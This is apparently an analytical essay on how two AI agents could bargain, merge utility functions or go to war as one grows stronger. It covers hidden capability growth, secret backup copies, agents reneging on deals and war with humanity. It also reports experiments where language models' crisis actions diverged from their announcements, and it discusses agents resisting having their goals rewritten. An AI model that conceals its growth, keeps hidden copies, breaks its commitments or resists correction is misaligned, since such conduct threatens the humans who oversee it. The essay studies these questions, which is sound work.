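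instead of 11.2. A's lock-in value in the next period, when it has the better odds, is also 9.92. That raises A's best credible offer today to 20 − 0.95 × 9.92 = 10.58, which is more than B can get by attacking. Backups have made a deal possible even though the war destroys no more than before, because A can no longer take as much once it is strong.

This benefit depends on the copies keeping something of value. A copy stored on a hidden disk with no machines to run it protects A's existence but gives A no share of the income. If B believes it can find and delete every copy, it may plan a more thorough attack. Copies that can rebuild themselves also weaken B's motive to attack, because winning would only set A back temporarily.

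Goldstein points out that data centres may be located inside human cities, so an attack on an AI system could kill a great many people. Those deaths would not deter A or B from war unless they care about the people or expect governments to retaliate.

### Growth that the other side cannot see

In the worked example, B knew exactly how strong A would become. Goldstein gives several reasons to doubt that humans could know this about AI. Test scores can't be converted into a probability of victory. AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and their developers can't determine their strategies by examining their internal workings. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, so their estimates might not converge even if they share data.

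Two AI agents would avoid some of this. They might reason in similar ways, especially if they were trained similarly, and each could run many simulated contests before deciding. But neither would have a record of real wars between AI agents, and both would have reasons to bluff.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines hidden growth in power between states. It starts from the premise that states often cause large shifts in power by investing in weapons, and that these investments take time to add to their power. In the meantime, a rival that detects the investment can attack while it still has the advantage. If the investment is fully visible, this threat deters it and peace holds. If the investment may go undetected, a state can be tempted to present the shift as an accomplished fact, and its rival may attack on suspicion.

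The worked example can show the size of the temptation. Suppose that A chooses whether to grow, and that the two agents split the surplus equally in every period. If A stays as it is, the contract is worth 6.8 to it. If it invests openly, B attacks and A expects 4.8, so A does better not to invest. If it invests without B noticing, it collects its 34 percent of today's income and then bargains from strength, which is worth

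0.34 + 0.95 × 13.2 = 12.88

B knows this. The contract is worth 13.2 to B if A is not growing, but only 0.66 + 0.95 × 6.8 = 7.12 if A is growing in secret. Attacking is worth 11.2. B therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that A is growing is more than about one in three, and some of those attacks will hit an A that was keeping its word. Debs and Monteiro's example of a preventive war on ambiguous evidence is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear programme.

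For an AI agent, the lag depends on how it grows. Training a large new model takes weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity and specialised hardware, which an observer might detect. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it onto more machines much faster. If A has finished a model that nobody outside has seen, the lag on that investment is nearly over, and B may learn about the model only when A starts to use it. Better software for an existing model could leave even less evidence.

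Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case also requires that the threatened party itself decides whether to invest. If A's developer makes that decision and cares little what happens to the current version of A, a threat against A does nothing to stop growth.

### Which version signed the contract

Developers mostly improve today's AI systems by replacing one model with another that has different internal parameters. "A" in the example would then be a line of models, and the version that signs a contract is not the one that later becomes strong enough to break it. A's power may rise in a step at each release, even if its long-run trend is smooth.

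The next version of A might have no record of the promise. It might also have a different goal, because training does not reliably reproduce the goals of earlier models. B would then have to worry that the successor might gain by reneging, and also that it might not consider itself a party to the deal. Even a sincere promise from the current A is a prediction about a system that someone else has yet to build.

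States manage a milder version of this problem. A new government normally inherits its predecessor's treaties, along with the territory, officials and records that make it recognisably the same state. Commercial agents get this continuity from the company that owns them, which remains liable for contracts it signed through one model after it switches to the next. Agents with no owner whom a court can reach would need something else that passes from version to version, such as money in an account that an independent program controls.

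Replacing an agent with newer versions could also help, because a developer might train each version to honour the commitments of earlier ones and let others test for it. No government can shape its successor's character so directly. But B would have to trust the tests, and trust the developer to keep training that way after A had become strong, so the commitment problem would then be between B and the developer.

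A related objection to Goldstein's argument is that AI systems belong to competing companies and countries and may have different goals. Without some kind of government, it is unclear how they could act together against humanity. Goldstein replies that they might build one gradually, starting with strikes, then funding shared research, and later setting up mutual protection and taxes, with cyberattacks to punish members that refuse to contribute. He also argues that they do not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised AI systems could fight like guerrillas. He thinks the bargaining model applies to a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones.

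Disunity on the AI side makes the commitment problem harder to solve. A loose movement can wage war for years, but it often cannot promise peace because its leaders do not control all its fighters. Similarly, if A were a thousand copies running for different customers, one copy could break the contract while the rest kept it, and B would need to know whether to blame all of A. On the other hand, A and B have no third parties with an interest in punishing whoever breaks the contract, and a world with many separate agents could provide them.

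### Experiments with current models

Some recent experiments have tested parts of this situation with language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. It used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, and each was told to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

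In the contract condition, each player proposed payments that would depend on what the players did. They voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. A contract could, for example, require a lone defector to pay the other player 2 points. The defector would end up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating would earn more points whatever the other player did. The other conditions were repeated play with the same partner, repeated play with changing partners whose past conduct was visible, and a mediator that could choose a move for any player who delegated the decision to it.

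The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 stands for what players get if everyone defects and 1 for what they get if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Condition | Average result | Result after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, detailed history | 0.23 | not calculated |
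| Changing partners, simple history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best on average, and both rely on a program that carries out what the players agreed to. Reputation, which could work without a court, did worst of the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues found that models in the reputation conditions cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Repeated play did very well after selection, which is encouraging for agents that expect to keep meeting. But the payoffs were fixed in advance, so no player could become strong enough to ignore its partner's retaliation.

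Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while the older GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Enforcing a contract could make cooperation reliable, but bargaining over its terms could still leave one side with much more of the gain.

The models did not respond to the chance of future rounds as theory predicts. In additional tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers varied the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. This made little difference to play with a fixed partner. Reputation worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The calculations for A and B assume agents that weigh the future consistently, which present models may not do.

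*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to simulating a shift in power, because some of its scenarios cast one state as a rising power and the other as a declining one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. On every turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

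In all of these power-transition games, Payne found that models reasoned as the theory predicts. Models playing the rising state wrote of seizing the opportunity, and models playing the declining state warned that giving way would invite further challenges. This is weak evidence that models would work out the logic for themselves, because the scenario included a line saying that the opportunity might not come again, which Claude quoted when explaining its opening move.

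The models' announcements are better evidence of whether they keep promises. Announcements matched actions about 70 percent of the time on average, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than announced 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. A rival that relied on Claude's record at low levels would have been wrong to trust its announcements at higher ones. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight.

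GPT-5.2 also illustrates the difference between capability and power. In the games without a deadline, it had more nuclear strength than its opponents, 57 percent to 43, but they did not believe it would use its weapons. Force that others believe an agent will never use adds nothing to their estimate of its lock-in value.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, in any of the games. This is weak evidence against the bargaining model, in which a weaker side usually gives way, because of how Payne scored the games. He scored them by territory, so one side's gain was the other's loss, and a player won outright by gaining enough of it. The models therefore had strong reasons to keep competing and almost no shared surplus to protect by settling. With only 21 games, and with deadlines tied to particular scenarios, differences between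 the models could also reflect the scenarios they played.

None of these experiments lets an agent sign a contract, grow stronger and then decide whether to keep it. In one version of the board game that Wyse and colleagues ran, players could default on promised payments, but nobody's power changed. Tewolde and colleagues used contracts that paid out automatically in single-round games. Payne's players had rising and declining roles but no contracts. A test of the commitment problem would need a contract that covers several rounds, a known rise in one agent's chance of winning, and an opportunity for the other to attack before that rise. Based on the worked example, if B makes the offers and war destroys 20 percent of the prize, B should keep the peace when A's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.55 in one round, but attack when it rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

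## Why a merged utility function removes the reason to renege

When A's chance of winning reaches 0.7, the 34/66 contract is still worth 6.8 to A, but fighting is worth 11.2. A wants exactly what it wanted when it signed, and growth has given it a better way to get it. It breaks the contract because it has a goal of its own and the strength to act on that goal. The argument for merging is that a merger removes at least one of the two:

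1. To renege, an agent needs a goal of its own that breaking the agreement would serve better than keeping it, and it needs the means to break the agreement.
2. A contract leaves each agent with its own goal and its own means. It can only add rewards for keeping the agreement and penalties for breaking it.
3. A completed merger replaces the two goals with one. If the agents build a joint successor, the merger also hands the means of both agents to a system that pursues the merged goal.
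4. Growth after the merger therefore changes what the merged system can do, but not whom it serves.

If all this is right, B no longer has to fear A's growth, because no remaining agent with any power would want to gain the extra 4.4 at B's expense.

### Penalties that A can outgrow

A contract protects B by penalizing A for leaving. The penalty has to increase as A grows, because A's gain from breaking the 34/66 contract, before any penalty, increases too.

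| A's chance of winning | What A can secure by fighting | A's gain from breaking the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 7.6 |

A penalty of 5 would hold A to the contract if A's chance were 0.7, but not if it rose above about 0.74. Someone would also have to collect the penalty from an agent that had just become harder to coerce.

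The penalty could come from A's own values, since an agent that cared enough about keeping its word would lose something by reneging even if nobody could punish it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that nobody should count on this. The MIRI researchers think humans came to dislike cheating because a good reputation helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, and because a general dislike was easier to evolve than the ability to work out when cheating would be worthwhile. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut. The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best, since a developer can train for promise-keeping on purpose. But the researchers also expect the effects of such training to break down as a system becomes far more capable. A weak AI's sincere promise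 might then not bind the strong AI it becomes, which is the situation where B needs A's promise to hold.

An agent could also have a reason to honour its deals while keeping its own goal and facing no penalty. Suppose other agents could read its program well enough to foresee whether it would keep a promise, and dealt only with agents that would. The agent would then benefit from being a promise-keeper. The MIRI researchers describe tournaments in which programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma after examining each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code and programming languages differ.

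This result weakens the claim that a contract can only add rewards and penalties. But for A and B, the proof would have to cover what A will choose after it has become much more capable. The MIRI researchers think two superintelligent systems might manage this, but that humans could not do it with an AI. A joint successor may be easier to check, as Dai thought, but its goal would also have to stay the same as it became more capable.

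### What each form of merger removes

If A and B each rewrite their own goals, A keeps its strength. After growing, it could still seize most of the income, but it would now judge the seizure by the combined goal, which counts B's loss as well as A's gain. If they instead hand their resources to a joint successor, A also loses the means to seize the income. The old A might still be running and still prefer 11.2 to 6.8, but it would have no machines or money to fight with. If A secretly kept a copy of itself and some machines, that copy would have a separate goal and the means to pursue it, so this works only if the agents can complete the merger safely.

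A shared goal doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Two rewritten agents may know different things, duplicate each other's work or misread each other's plans. But both would want to correct such mistakes once they noticed them, whereas an agent that reneges gets what it wanted.

Growth could also damage the merged goal itself. Like any line of models, the successor might not pass its goal on intact to new versions, and parts of a large system that adapt to different tasks might develop different goals. The merged system could then end up serving neither A nor B. This differs from reneging because neither original agent planned it or gains from it, but B would be right to count it as a drawback of merging. The risk is greater if the agents have no explicit utility functions and simply train a successor to act on some compromise between them. Nobody could then read off the weight it gives to each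 side, at the start or later.

### A goal that splits the income

Suppose that the drift does not happen and the successor pursues exactly the weighted sum that A and B agreed on. It does not follow that it will divide the income 34/66. Let x be the share of each period's income that the successor spends on A's goal, leaving 1 − x for B's. If each agent values every unit of income equally, as the worked example has assumed so far, the merged goal is

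U = w·x + (1−w)·(1−x)

Like the successor that made only paperclips, this one spends everything on the goal with the larger weight. If w is exactly 0.5, x drops out of the formula. Every split then scores the same, so the successor has no reason to choose a 34/66 split or to stay with it. In economics, Marimon and Werner (2021) note that linear preferences, in which each extra unit is worth as much as the last, are one reason a problem with given weights may have more than one solution.

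A stable division needs diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to a goal that already has a lot. The simplest case is the logarithm:

U = w·ln(x) + (1−w)·ln(1−x)

U is highest when a little more income adds as much to U whether it is spent on A's goal or B's. That happens when w/x = (1−w)/(1−x), so x = w. With w = 0.34, the successor spends 34 percent of the income on A's goal in every period, the same share the contract would have set.

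The same formula shows why a rewritten A would leave the division alone. Suppose it could seize the extra 4.4 with no fighting and no risk, raising the share that goes to A's old goal from 34 to 56 percent. U, which the rewritten A now maximizes, would fall from about −0.64 to −0.74, so A would have no reason to take the income.

An agent with an exactly logarithmic goal would regard ending up with nothing as infinitely bad, so it would never fight a war that risked this. But replacing linear values with logarithmic ones doesn't remove the temptation to renege if the loser keeps something. Suppose the loser retains a fifth of what the war leaves, as in the case of agents with backups. The winner then has 64 percent of the original income in each period and the loser 16 percent. To a logarithmic A with a 0.7 chance of winning, this gamble is worth as much as a certain 42 percent, so A would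 still break a contract that gave it 34 percent.

### Growth can change the shares

As the merged system grows, it may become better at serving one goal than the other. If its discoveries let A's projects use a quarter of the resources they once needed, the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| How each goal values an amount x | Weight on A that gives a 34/66 split | A's share after its projects become four times cheaper |
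|---|---|---|
| x (no diminishing returns) | 0.50, where any other split is equally good | 100% |
| √x | 0.42 | 67% |
| ln(x) | 0.34 | 34% |
| −1/x | 0.21 | 20% |

If the utility from each goal is logarithmic, the share of income the successor spends on a goal equals that goal's weight in the merged utility function, whatever the successor invents. If returns diminish more slowly than that, the successor shifts income towards a goal that has become easier to achieve. If they diminish faster, it shifts income away from that goal, because a smaller amount now achieves the same result.

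The shares can move even further if the two goals differ in shape. Suppose A values every unit equally, B values income logarithmically, and the weight on A is about 0.60. The successor then initially spends 0.34 of its one available unit on A's goal and 0.66 on B's. If its growth later raises its income to ten units, it still spends 0.66 on B's goal, because any further unit adds more to U when spent on A's. A's goal gets the other 9.34 units, or 93 percent.

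Nobody has broken the agreement in any of these cases. The successor is doing what A and B asked, and B may be no worse off than before the growth. But B might be surprised if it had thought of the weight as a promised share. The claim that growth doesn't change whom the system serves is true only in the sense that the goal stays the same. The amount each side receives can still change a great deal, and B should work out how before it agrees.

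### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

Agents with linear values could still tell their successor to use logarithms, and they would get their 34/66 split. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what they would give up. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) considers a group whose members each rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. If the group also ranks prospects by expected utility, and never goes against a preference that all its members share, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

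With two agents, each outcome is a point with coordinates (U_A, U_B). Expected utility is an average, so a lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points. If two outcomes or lotteries have the same point, both agents are indifferent between them, and the group should be too, so the group's utility depends only on the point. The group also judges lotteries by averages, so its utility must change at a constant rate along every straight line. Only weighted sums of U_A and U_B, possibly with a constant added, have that property.

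A successor that uses logarithms for agents with linear values breaks the theorem's conditions, and it will sometimes turn down a gamble that both agents want. Suppose it can either divide one unit of income 34/66 or toss a coin that produces one unit for A's goal on heads and 1.5 units for B's goal on tails, with nothing for the other goal. Both agents prefer the coin toss, which gives A an average of 0.5 instead of 0.34 and B an average of 0.75 instead of 0.66. The logarithmic successor refuses it because either result would leave one goal with nothing. A and B may think a predictable division is worth the lower averages, but they should know about the tradeoff.

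The theorem does not determine the weights, and they still depend on how the agents scale their utilities. Mononen summarises this long-standing criticism in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In the table of shares, weights of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.21 all give A a 34 percent share.

The theorem also assumes that A and B assign the same probabilities to events. If they don't, both may prefer a plan that no single set of beliefs would recommend, as with the two AIs that were each sure of a different combination for the safe. They could instead agree to shift the weights towards whichever agent's predictions turn out to be right. The weights would then change by a rule in the merged goal, and no separate agent could force a change by becoming stronger.

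### Drawing lots before building the successor

Linear agents can also draw lots, with a 34 percent chance that the successor will pursue only A's goal and a 66 percent chance that it will pursue only B's. A then expects 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 and B expects 13.2, the same as the contract promised and more than either could expect from fighting today.

A weighted sum can't produce this lottery by itself, because an expected utility maximiser never values a coin toss between two results more than the better result. This is a problem for the two AIs that each need 60 percent of the universe, since only something like a coin toss would persuade both to merge. Dai concluded from their case that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an irrational one. He thought decision theory was made to describe individuals and might need extending to agents that represent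 groups.

A and B can avoid that conclusion by holding the draw before they switch the successor on, then building an ordinary maximiser of the winning goal. Nothing about that successor is irrational. But if they hand over their assets only after the draw, they face Powell's objection to lotteries, that the loser can fight anyway.

Dai gave an example of this failure in 2019. A strong country would conquer a weak one with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the strong country taking over on nine of the ten numbers. But if the strong country loses the roll and nothing binds it, it will attack anyway. Agreeing to the roll therefore makes the weak country worse off, because it raises the chance of being taken over to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Letting the strong country take over for certain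 and compensate the weak one for its lost 0.1 chance of staying independent wouldn't work either, because after the takeover the strong country could seize everything the weak country owned, including the compensation.

A draw between A and B with the same odds would work if both had already put their assets where neither could reach them. If A lost, it might regret the result but couldn't contest it. For the same reason, any growth A would have achieved after the draw would no longer threaten B.

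The successor must not be able to influence the draw. Suppose A and B switched it on early, with instructions to pursue A's goal if some later event happened and B's goal otherwise. The successor would expect to score higher under one of the two goals, perhaps because paperclips are easier to make than staples, and would try to bring about the outcome that led to that goal. It can't manipulate a public draw that A and B both watch before it exists.

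*Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) describes a similar problem in the mathematics of contracts. A planner chooses a division by giving each party a weight. Where the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient results, has a flat stretch, a range of divisions scores equally well, and a planner who looks only at the weights may pick one that breaks an earlier promise. Cole and Kubler's solution is for the planner to hold a lottery between the two ends of the flat stretch and record which end came up. A and B need the same kind of record, because a successor that knew only the odds, 34 to 66, would have no reason to stay with the result of the first draw.

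The better method for A and B therefore depends on what they want. If their returns diminish, the weighted sum gives both of them something, while each would risk getting nothing in a lottery. If their values are linear, or if they need some minimum to benefit, the lottery is better.

### How the weight moves when agents can leave

Economists have studied contracts that nobody can force either party to keep. Their results express the difference between contracts and mergers in terms of the weight. In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993), two agents share a fixed total income, and chance decides how much of it each one receives in every period. Both are better off if the lucky one helps the unlucky one, but neither can commit to future help. If either cheats, both live on their own incomes from then on.

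Kocherlakota gives an example in which equal sharing is impossible. Each period, one of two agents receives one unit and the other receives nothing, with equal chances. An agent gets utility √c from an amount c, and utility next period is worth half as much as utility today. For the agent that has just received the unit, sharing equally forever is worth 0.71/0.5, or about 1.41. Keeping the unit and living alone afterwards is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent keeps it. With the other numbers unchanged, equal sharing becomes possible when next period's utility is worth at least 0.59 times today's.

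When an equal split won't hold, an efficient arrangement has to give the tempted agent enough to stay. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that the lucky agent gives something up today in return for a promise of more later. If neither agent is tempted, the division doesn't change. Agents eventually share risk perfectly if they are patient enough, but less patient agents never do.

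*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) reduces the pattern to a simple rule. In each situation, there is a range of divisions that both parties prefer to leaving the arrangement. They keep the previous division if it is inside that range and otherwise move to the nearest end, which gives the tempted party just enough to stay.

Suppose A and B have logarithmic utility and their backups save a fifth of what a war leaves. After A has grown, it will stay for 42 percent of the income or more, and B will stay for 24 percent or more, so neither agent will leave if A's share is between 42 and 76 percent. The old share of 34 percent is below that range, so the contract raises it to 42 percent. With logarithmic utility, this means A's weight has risen from 0.34 to 0.42 because A became able to take more.

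Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, developed a general method for contracts of this kind, in which the planner tracks an additional variable. As Cole and Kubler explain, this variable is a weight that records the promises the planner has already made. A party's weight goes up each time it has to be given more to stay. In Cole and Kubler's example, two parties divide a pie of fixed size in each period. One of them, the agent, will initially accept a deal worth as much to it as a fifth of the pie for ever. In each later period, it has an even chance of receiving an outside offer worth two thirds of the pie for ever. Without a promise from the agent to stay, the other party can keep it only by matching the offer. The efficient contract raises the agent's share to two thirds the first time the offer comes and keeps it there, even if the offer never comes again.

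Under any contract that A is free to leave, B knows when it signs that the terms will shift in A's favor as A gains power. A merger fixes A's weight at 0.34, and no later event raises it, because there is no longer a separate party that could walk away. B gains from this at A's expense. Whether A would agree to 0.34 when it could wait and insist on more depends on how the two bargain over the weights.

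There is some evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. Ligon and colleagues used records of income and consumption from three villages in India, where households help each other through gifts and loans that no court enforces. They compared several models, including one in which households share all risks. The model in which households keep promises only while they benefit from doing so predicted consumption best in all three villages. It was worse at explaining differences between households, since the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted.

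B is in a weaker position than the villagers. A household with a good harvest expects a bad one sooner or later, so it has its own reasons to keep the arrangement going, and the more patient it is, the stronger those reasons are. But if A has permanently outgrown B, it values peace only because fighting is wasteful, and B can't appeal to a future in which A will need help.

### Goals that mention the agent itself

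The claim that a merger removes the separate goal assumes that someone else can pursue that goal. This is clearly true of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, because it values a paperclip the same whoever makes it. If a successor would make more paperclips than the agent expects to make on its own, the agent has no objection to handing over its assets, or even to the successor melting it down for wire, because it values its own survival only as a way to get paperclips.

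Other goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent itself, such as surviving, owning things or being in charge. One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to imagine replacing the agent with another system that makes exactly as many paperclips, or whatever else the agent wants made. A paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to the replacement, but an agent that wants to survive would object to it.

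Some indexical goals are easy to rewrite in a form that a successor can pursue. "That I survive" becomes "that the program called A keeps running", and the successor can set machines aside for it. If A needs only one percent of the income to run safely and cares little about anything else, the successor can give it that and spend the other 99 percent on B's goal. Both would do far better than in a war. The agents do have to agree on what counts as A, including whether the successor must still protect the program after an upgrade or a move to other hardware.

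In this arrangement A still exists and has its own goal, so the merger depends entirely on taking away A's means to act on it. A can't renege if "resources for A" means that the successor keeps it running but gives it no control over money or machines. But if the successor gives A 34 percent of the income to spend as it likes, there are two parties again, and the successor could end up in B's old position.

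The danger is smaller than before, though, because the successor received everything A knew. Suppose A was growing faster because of better research methods. The successor now has those methods too and, with 66 percent of the income, can improve at the same rate. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, A's chance stays at 0.34. Fighting is then worth 16 × 0.34 = 5.44 to A, less than the 6.8 it already has. The commitment problem would return if A later made a discovery that the successor couldn't copy.

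A will refuse to become a beneficiary if it cares about making the decisions itself, even if the successor would make all the same decisions on its behalf. A founder who wants to run a company will likewise refuse every offer that puts the buyer in charge, though an investor who wants only the money would sell to anyone who paid enough. The successor could give A control of something, but A could use any control it receives to break the agreement.

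Two agents that each want to be the one in control have few goals they can merge, but they could still avoid a war by drawing lots. Both could hand their assets to a neutral system whose only task is to hold the draw and give everything to the winner, which would leave the loser no means of contesting the result. The system would then stop, so the agents would need to trust it with all their assets, but only for a short time.

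Rewriting is especially hard for an agent that wants to remain as it is. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their utility functions, and this applies to ordinary goals as well. A paperclip maximiser resists having its goal changed because a changed version would make fewer paperclips, so it would accept the change in a good enough deal. If A values having its present goal for its own sake, it would see being rewritten as a kind of death. It might accept a joint successor that left it intact on a protected machine, but refuse to rewrite itself whatever it was offered.

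Two agents can have the same code and still have conflicting goals. Suppose A's goal is "that I have as many resources as possible", and A copies itself. In each copy, "I" refers to that copy, so a machine that goes to one is a loss to the other, and they can fight over it as A and B would. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser don't have this conflict, because they want the same paperclips and so already share a goal without merging.

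A selfish agent can prevent the quarrel more easily before it copies itself than afterwards. While there is only one A, it can rewrite its goal so that both future copies will value the total they hold together. It gives up little by doing so if it expects to continue as both copies, or has no idea which of them it will be. Once the copies exist, they can face the same problem as A and B on a smaller scale, because one may have more machines or be improving faster than the other and will then see less reason to agree to equal terms.

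This also matters to B, because if A is a thousand copies that each favour themselves, merging with one leaves 999 agents with their own goals and perhaps their own machines. B would need all of them to join. The merged goal would also have to give a fixed weight to the whole group, however many copies it contains. If each copy had its own weight, A could increase its side's share of the future by copying itself just before the merger.

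## Setting the weights when one agent expects to grow

A merger stops A from using its growth against B later, so A has good reason to ask for a larger weight in the merged goal beforehand. Efficiency alone doesn't determine how large that weight should be, since even a weight that nearly ignores B is efficient. The limits come from what each agent expects if the talks fail, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, because neither agent will join a merger that is worth less to it than that.

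### What A's future is worth today

If B can attack as soon as talks fail, A expects 4.8 of the total of 20 and B expects 11.2. A therefore needs at least 24 percent to merge and B needs at least 56 percent, so both prefer merging to fighting when A's share is between 24 and 44 percent. These figures assume that each unit of income is worth the same as the last, so A's share is best read as its chance of winning a draw held before the merger. For agents with diminishing returns, fighting is a worse gamble, so the range is wider.

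That range gives A nothing for the power it would have next period, because A can reach a 0.7 chance of winning only if B lets it, and B would attack first. But if B can't attack, perhaps because it doesn't know where A's machines are, A can wait one period and secure 11.2, which is worth 0.95 × 11.2 = 10.64 today. A will then refuse any merger that gives it less than about 53 percent, even if it expects B to take all of today's income and the whole surplus later. If A expected to keep 34 percent of today's income and half of the later surplus, waiting would be worth 12.88 and it would refuse anything below 64 percent.

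In an intermediate case, A and B may both be unsure whether B could attack in time. If each puts the chance at one half, refusing is worth 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 10.64 = 7.72 to A and 0.5 × 11.2 + 0.5 × 9.36 = 10.28 to B.

| Chance that B can attack in time | Least that A will accept | Most that B will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 44% |
| 50% | 39% | 49% |
| 0% | 53% | 53% |

So when the agents merge, B compensates A for its expected future power by giving A's goals extra weight, in proportion to the chance that A would have survived to use that power.

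The range narrows as the danger of an attack falls, because avoiding a war is the only gain from merging in this example. If B can't attack, the two agents can stay separate, renegotiate peacefully and still divide the full 20. Both would then have a reason to merge only if it saved them something else, such as the effort of monitoring a contract.

### Who gains from delay

Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 0.1 each period and either agent can start a war at any time. If they merge today, A's share will be between 24 and 44 percent. If they merge next period, it will be between 32 and 52 percent of what is left, and the period after that, between 40 and 60 percent. Each period of talks lowers B's share by about eight percentage points, so B wants to finish quickly and A would like to keep talking. B can't easily tell whether A is checking the terms carefully or stalling.

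B can set a deadline and threaten to attack if A misses it. The threat is believable if A rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in one period, because B would still get 11.2 by attacking and at most 9.36 by waiting. If the rise takes five periods and B expects to collect the surplus in the meantime, waiting is worth 11.33 to B, which is more than attacking, so A can ignore the deadline. A's prospects are worth 0.95⁵ × 11.2 = 8.67 today, so it will refuse anything below about 43 percent. An agent that grows slowly may therefore bargain harder than one that grows fast, because its rival has less reason to stop it.

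Uncertainty can give both sides a reason to agree early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers that each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one unit. Both powers value resources logarithmically, so a tenfold increase is always worth the same to them. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

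The gain from such a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. An even split suits both powers only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. A leader with a 99 percent chance values the gamble at 9,120 units, so it will leave its rival no more than 880. The same reasoning applies to A and B if A's growth is uncertain and both dislike risk, so A might accept a smaller share today than it expects to be able to demand later.

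Forethought weighs these gains against the drawback that an early deal fixes the terms before the parties have had time to learn more about the world or reflect on their own values. This matters more for a merger than for most contracts, since A and B can't change the weights once the successor has taken over. Two agents that expect to understand their goals much better in a year may find it worth waiting, even though one of them will then have to accept worse terms.

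### When the agents disagree about A's growth

Suppose again that B can't attack, but neither agent is sure that A will grow. A puts the chance at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.3. If A doesn't grow, its lock-in value will stay at 4.8, which is worth 4.56 today, or 22.8 percent of the total. A therefore values waiting at about 50 percent of the total (0.9 × 53.2 + 0.1 × 22.8), while B thinks waiting is worth only about 32 percent to A, so no fixed share satisfies both.

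They can still agree by making the share depend on what happens. If A gets 53.2 percent when the growth arrives and 22.8 percent when it doesn't, each agent expects to do exactly as well as it would by waiting. Any saving from the merger then makes both better off. They don't have to settle who is right about A's growth, because each accepts the terms based on its own prediction.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this result. Two parties build a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree. Critch showed that a plan for the machine is Pareto-efficient only if, at every step, it chooses the action with the highest value of

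w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

Here w_A and w_B are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. P_A is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's own actions. E_A is the utility A expects from the action, given its beliefs. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for B. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted what it observed.

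In Critch's illustration, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an even split gives each 20. No fixed weighting of their utilities produces this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Bob always gets the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and Alice always gets it if her weight is above two thirds.

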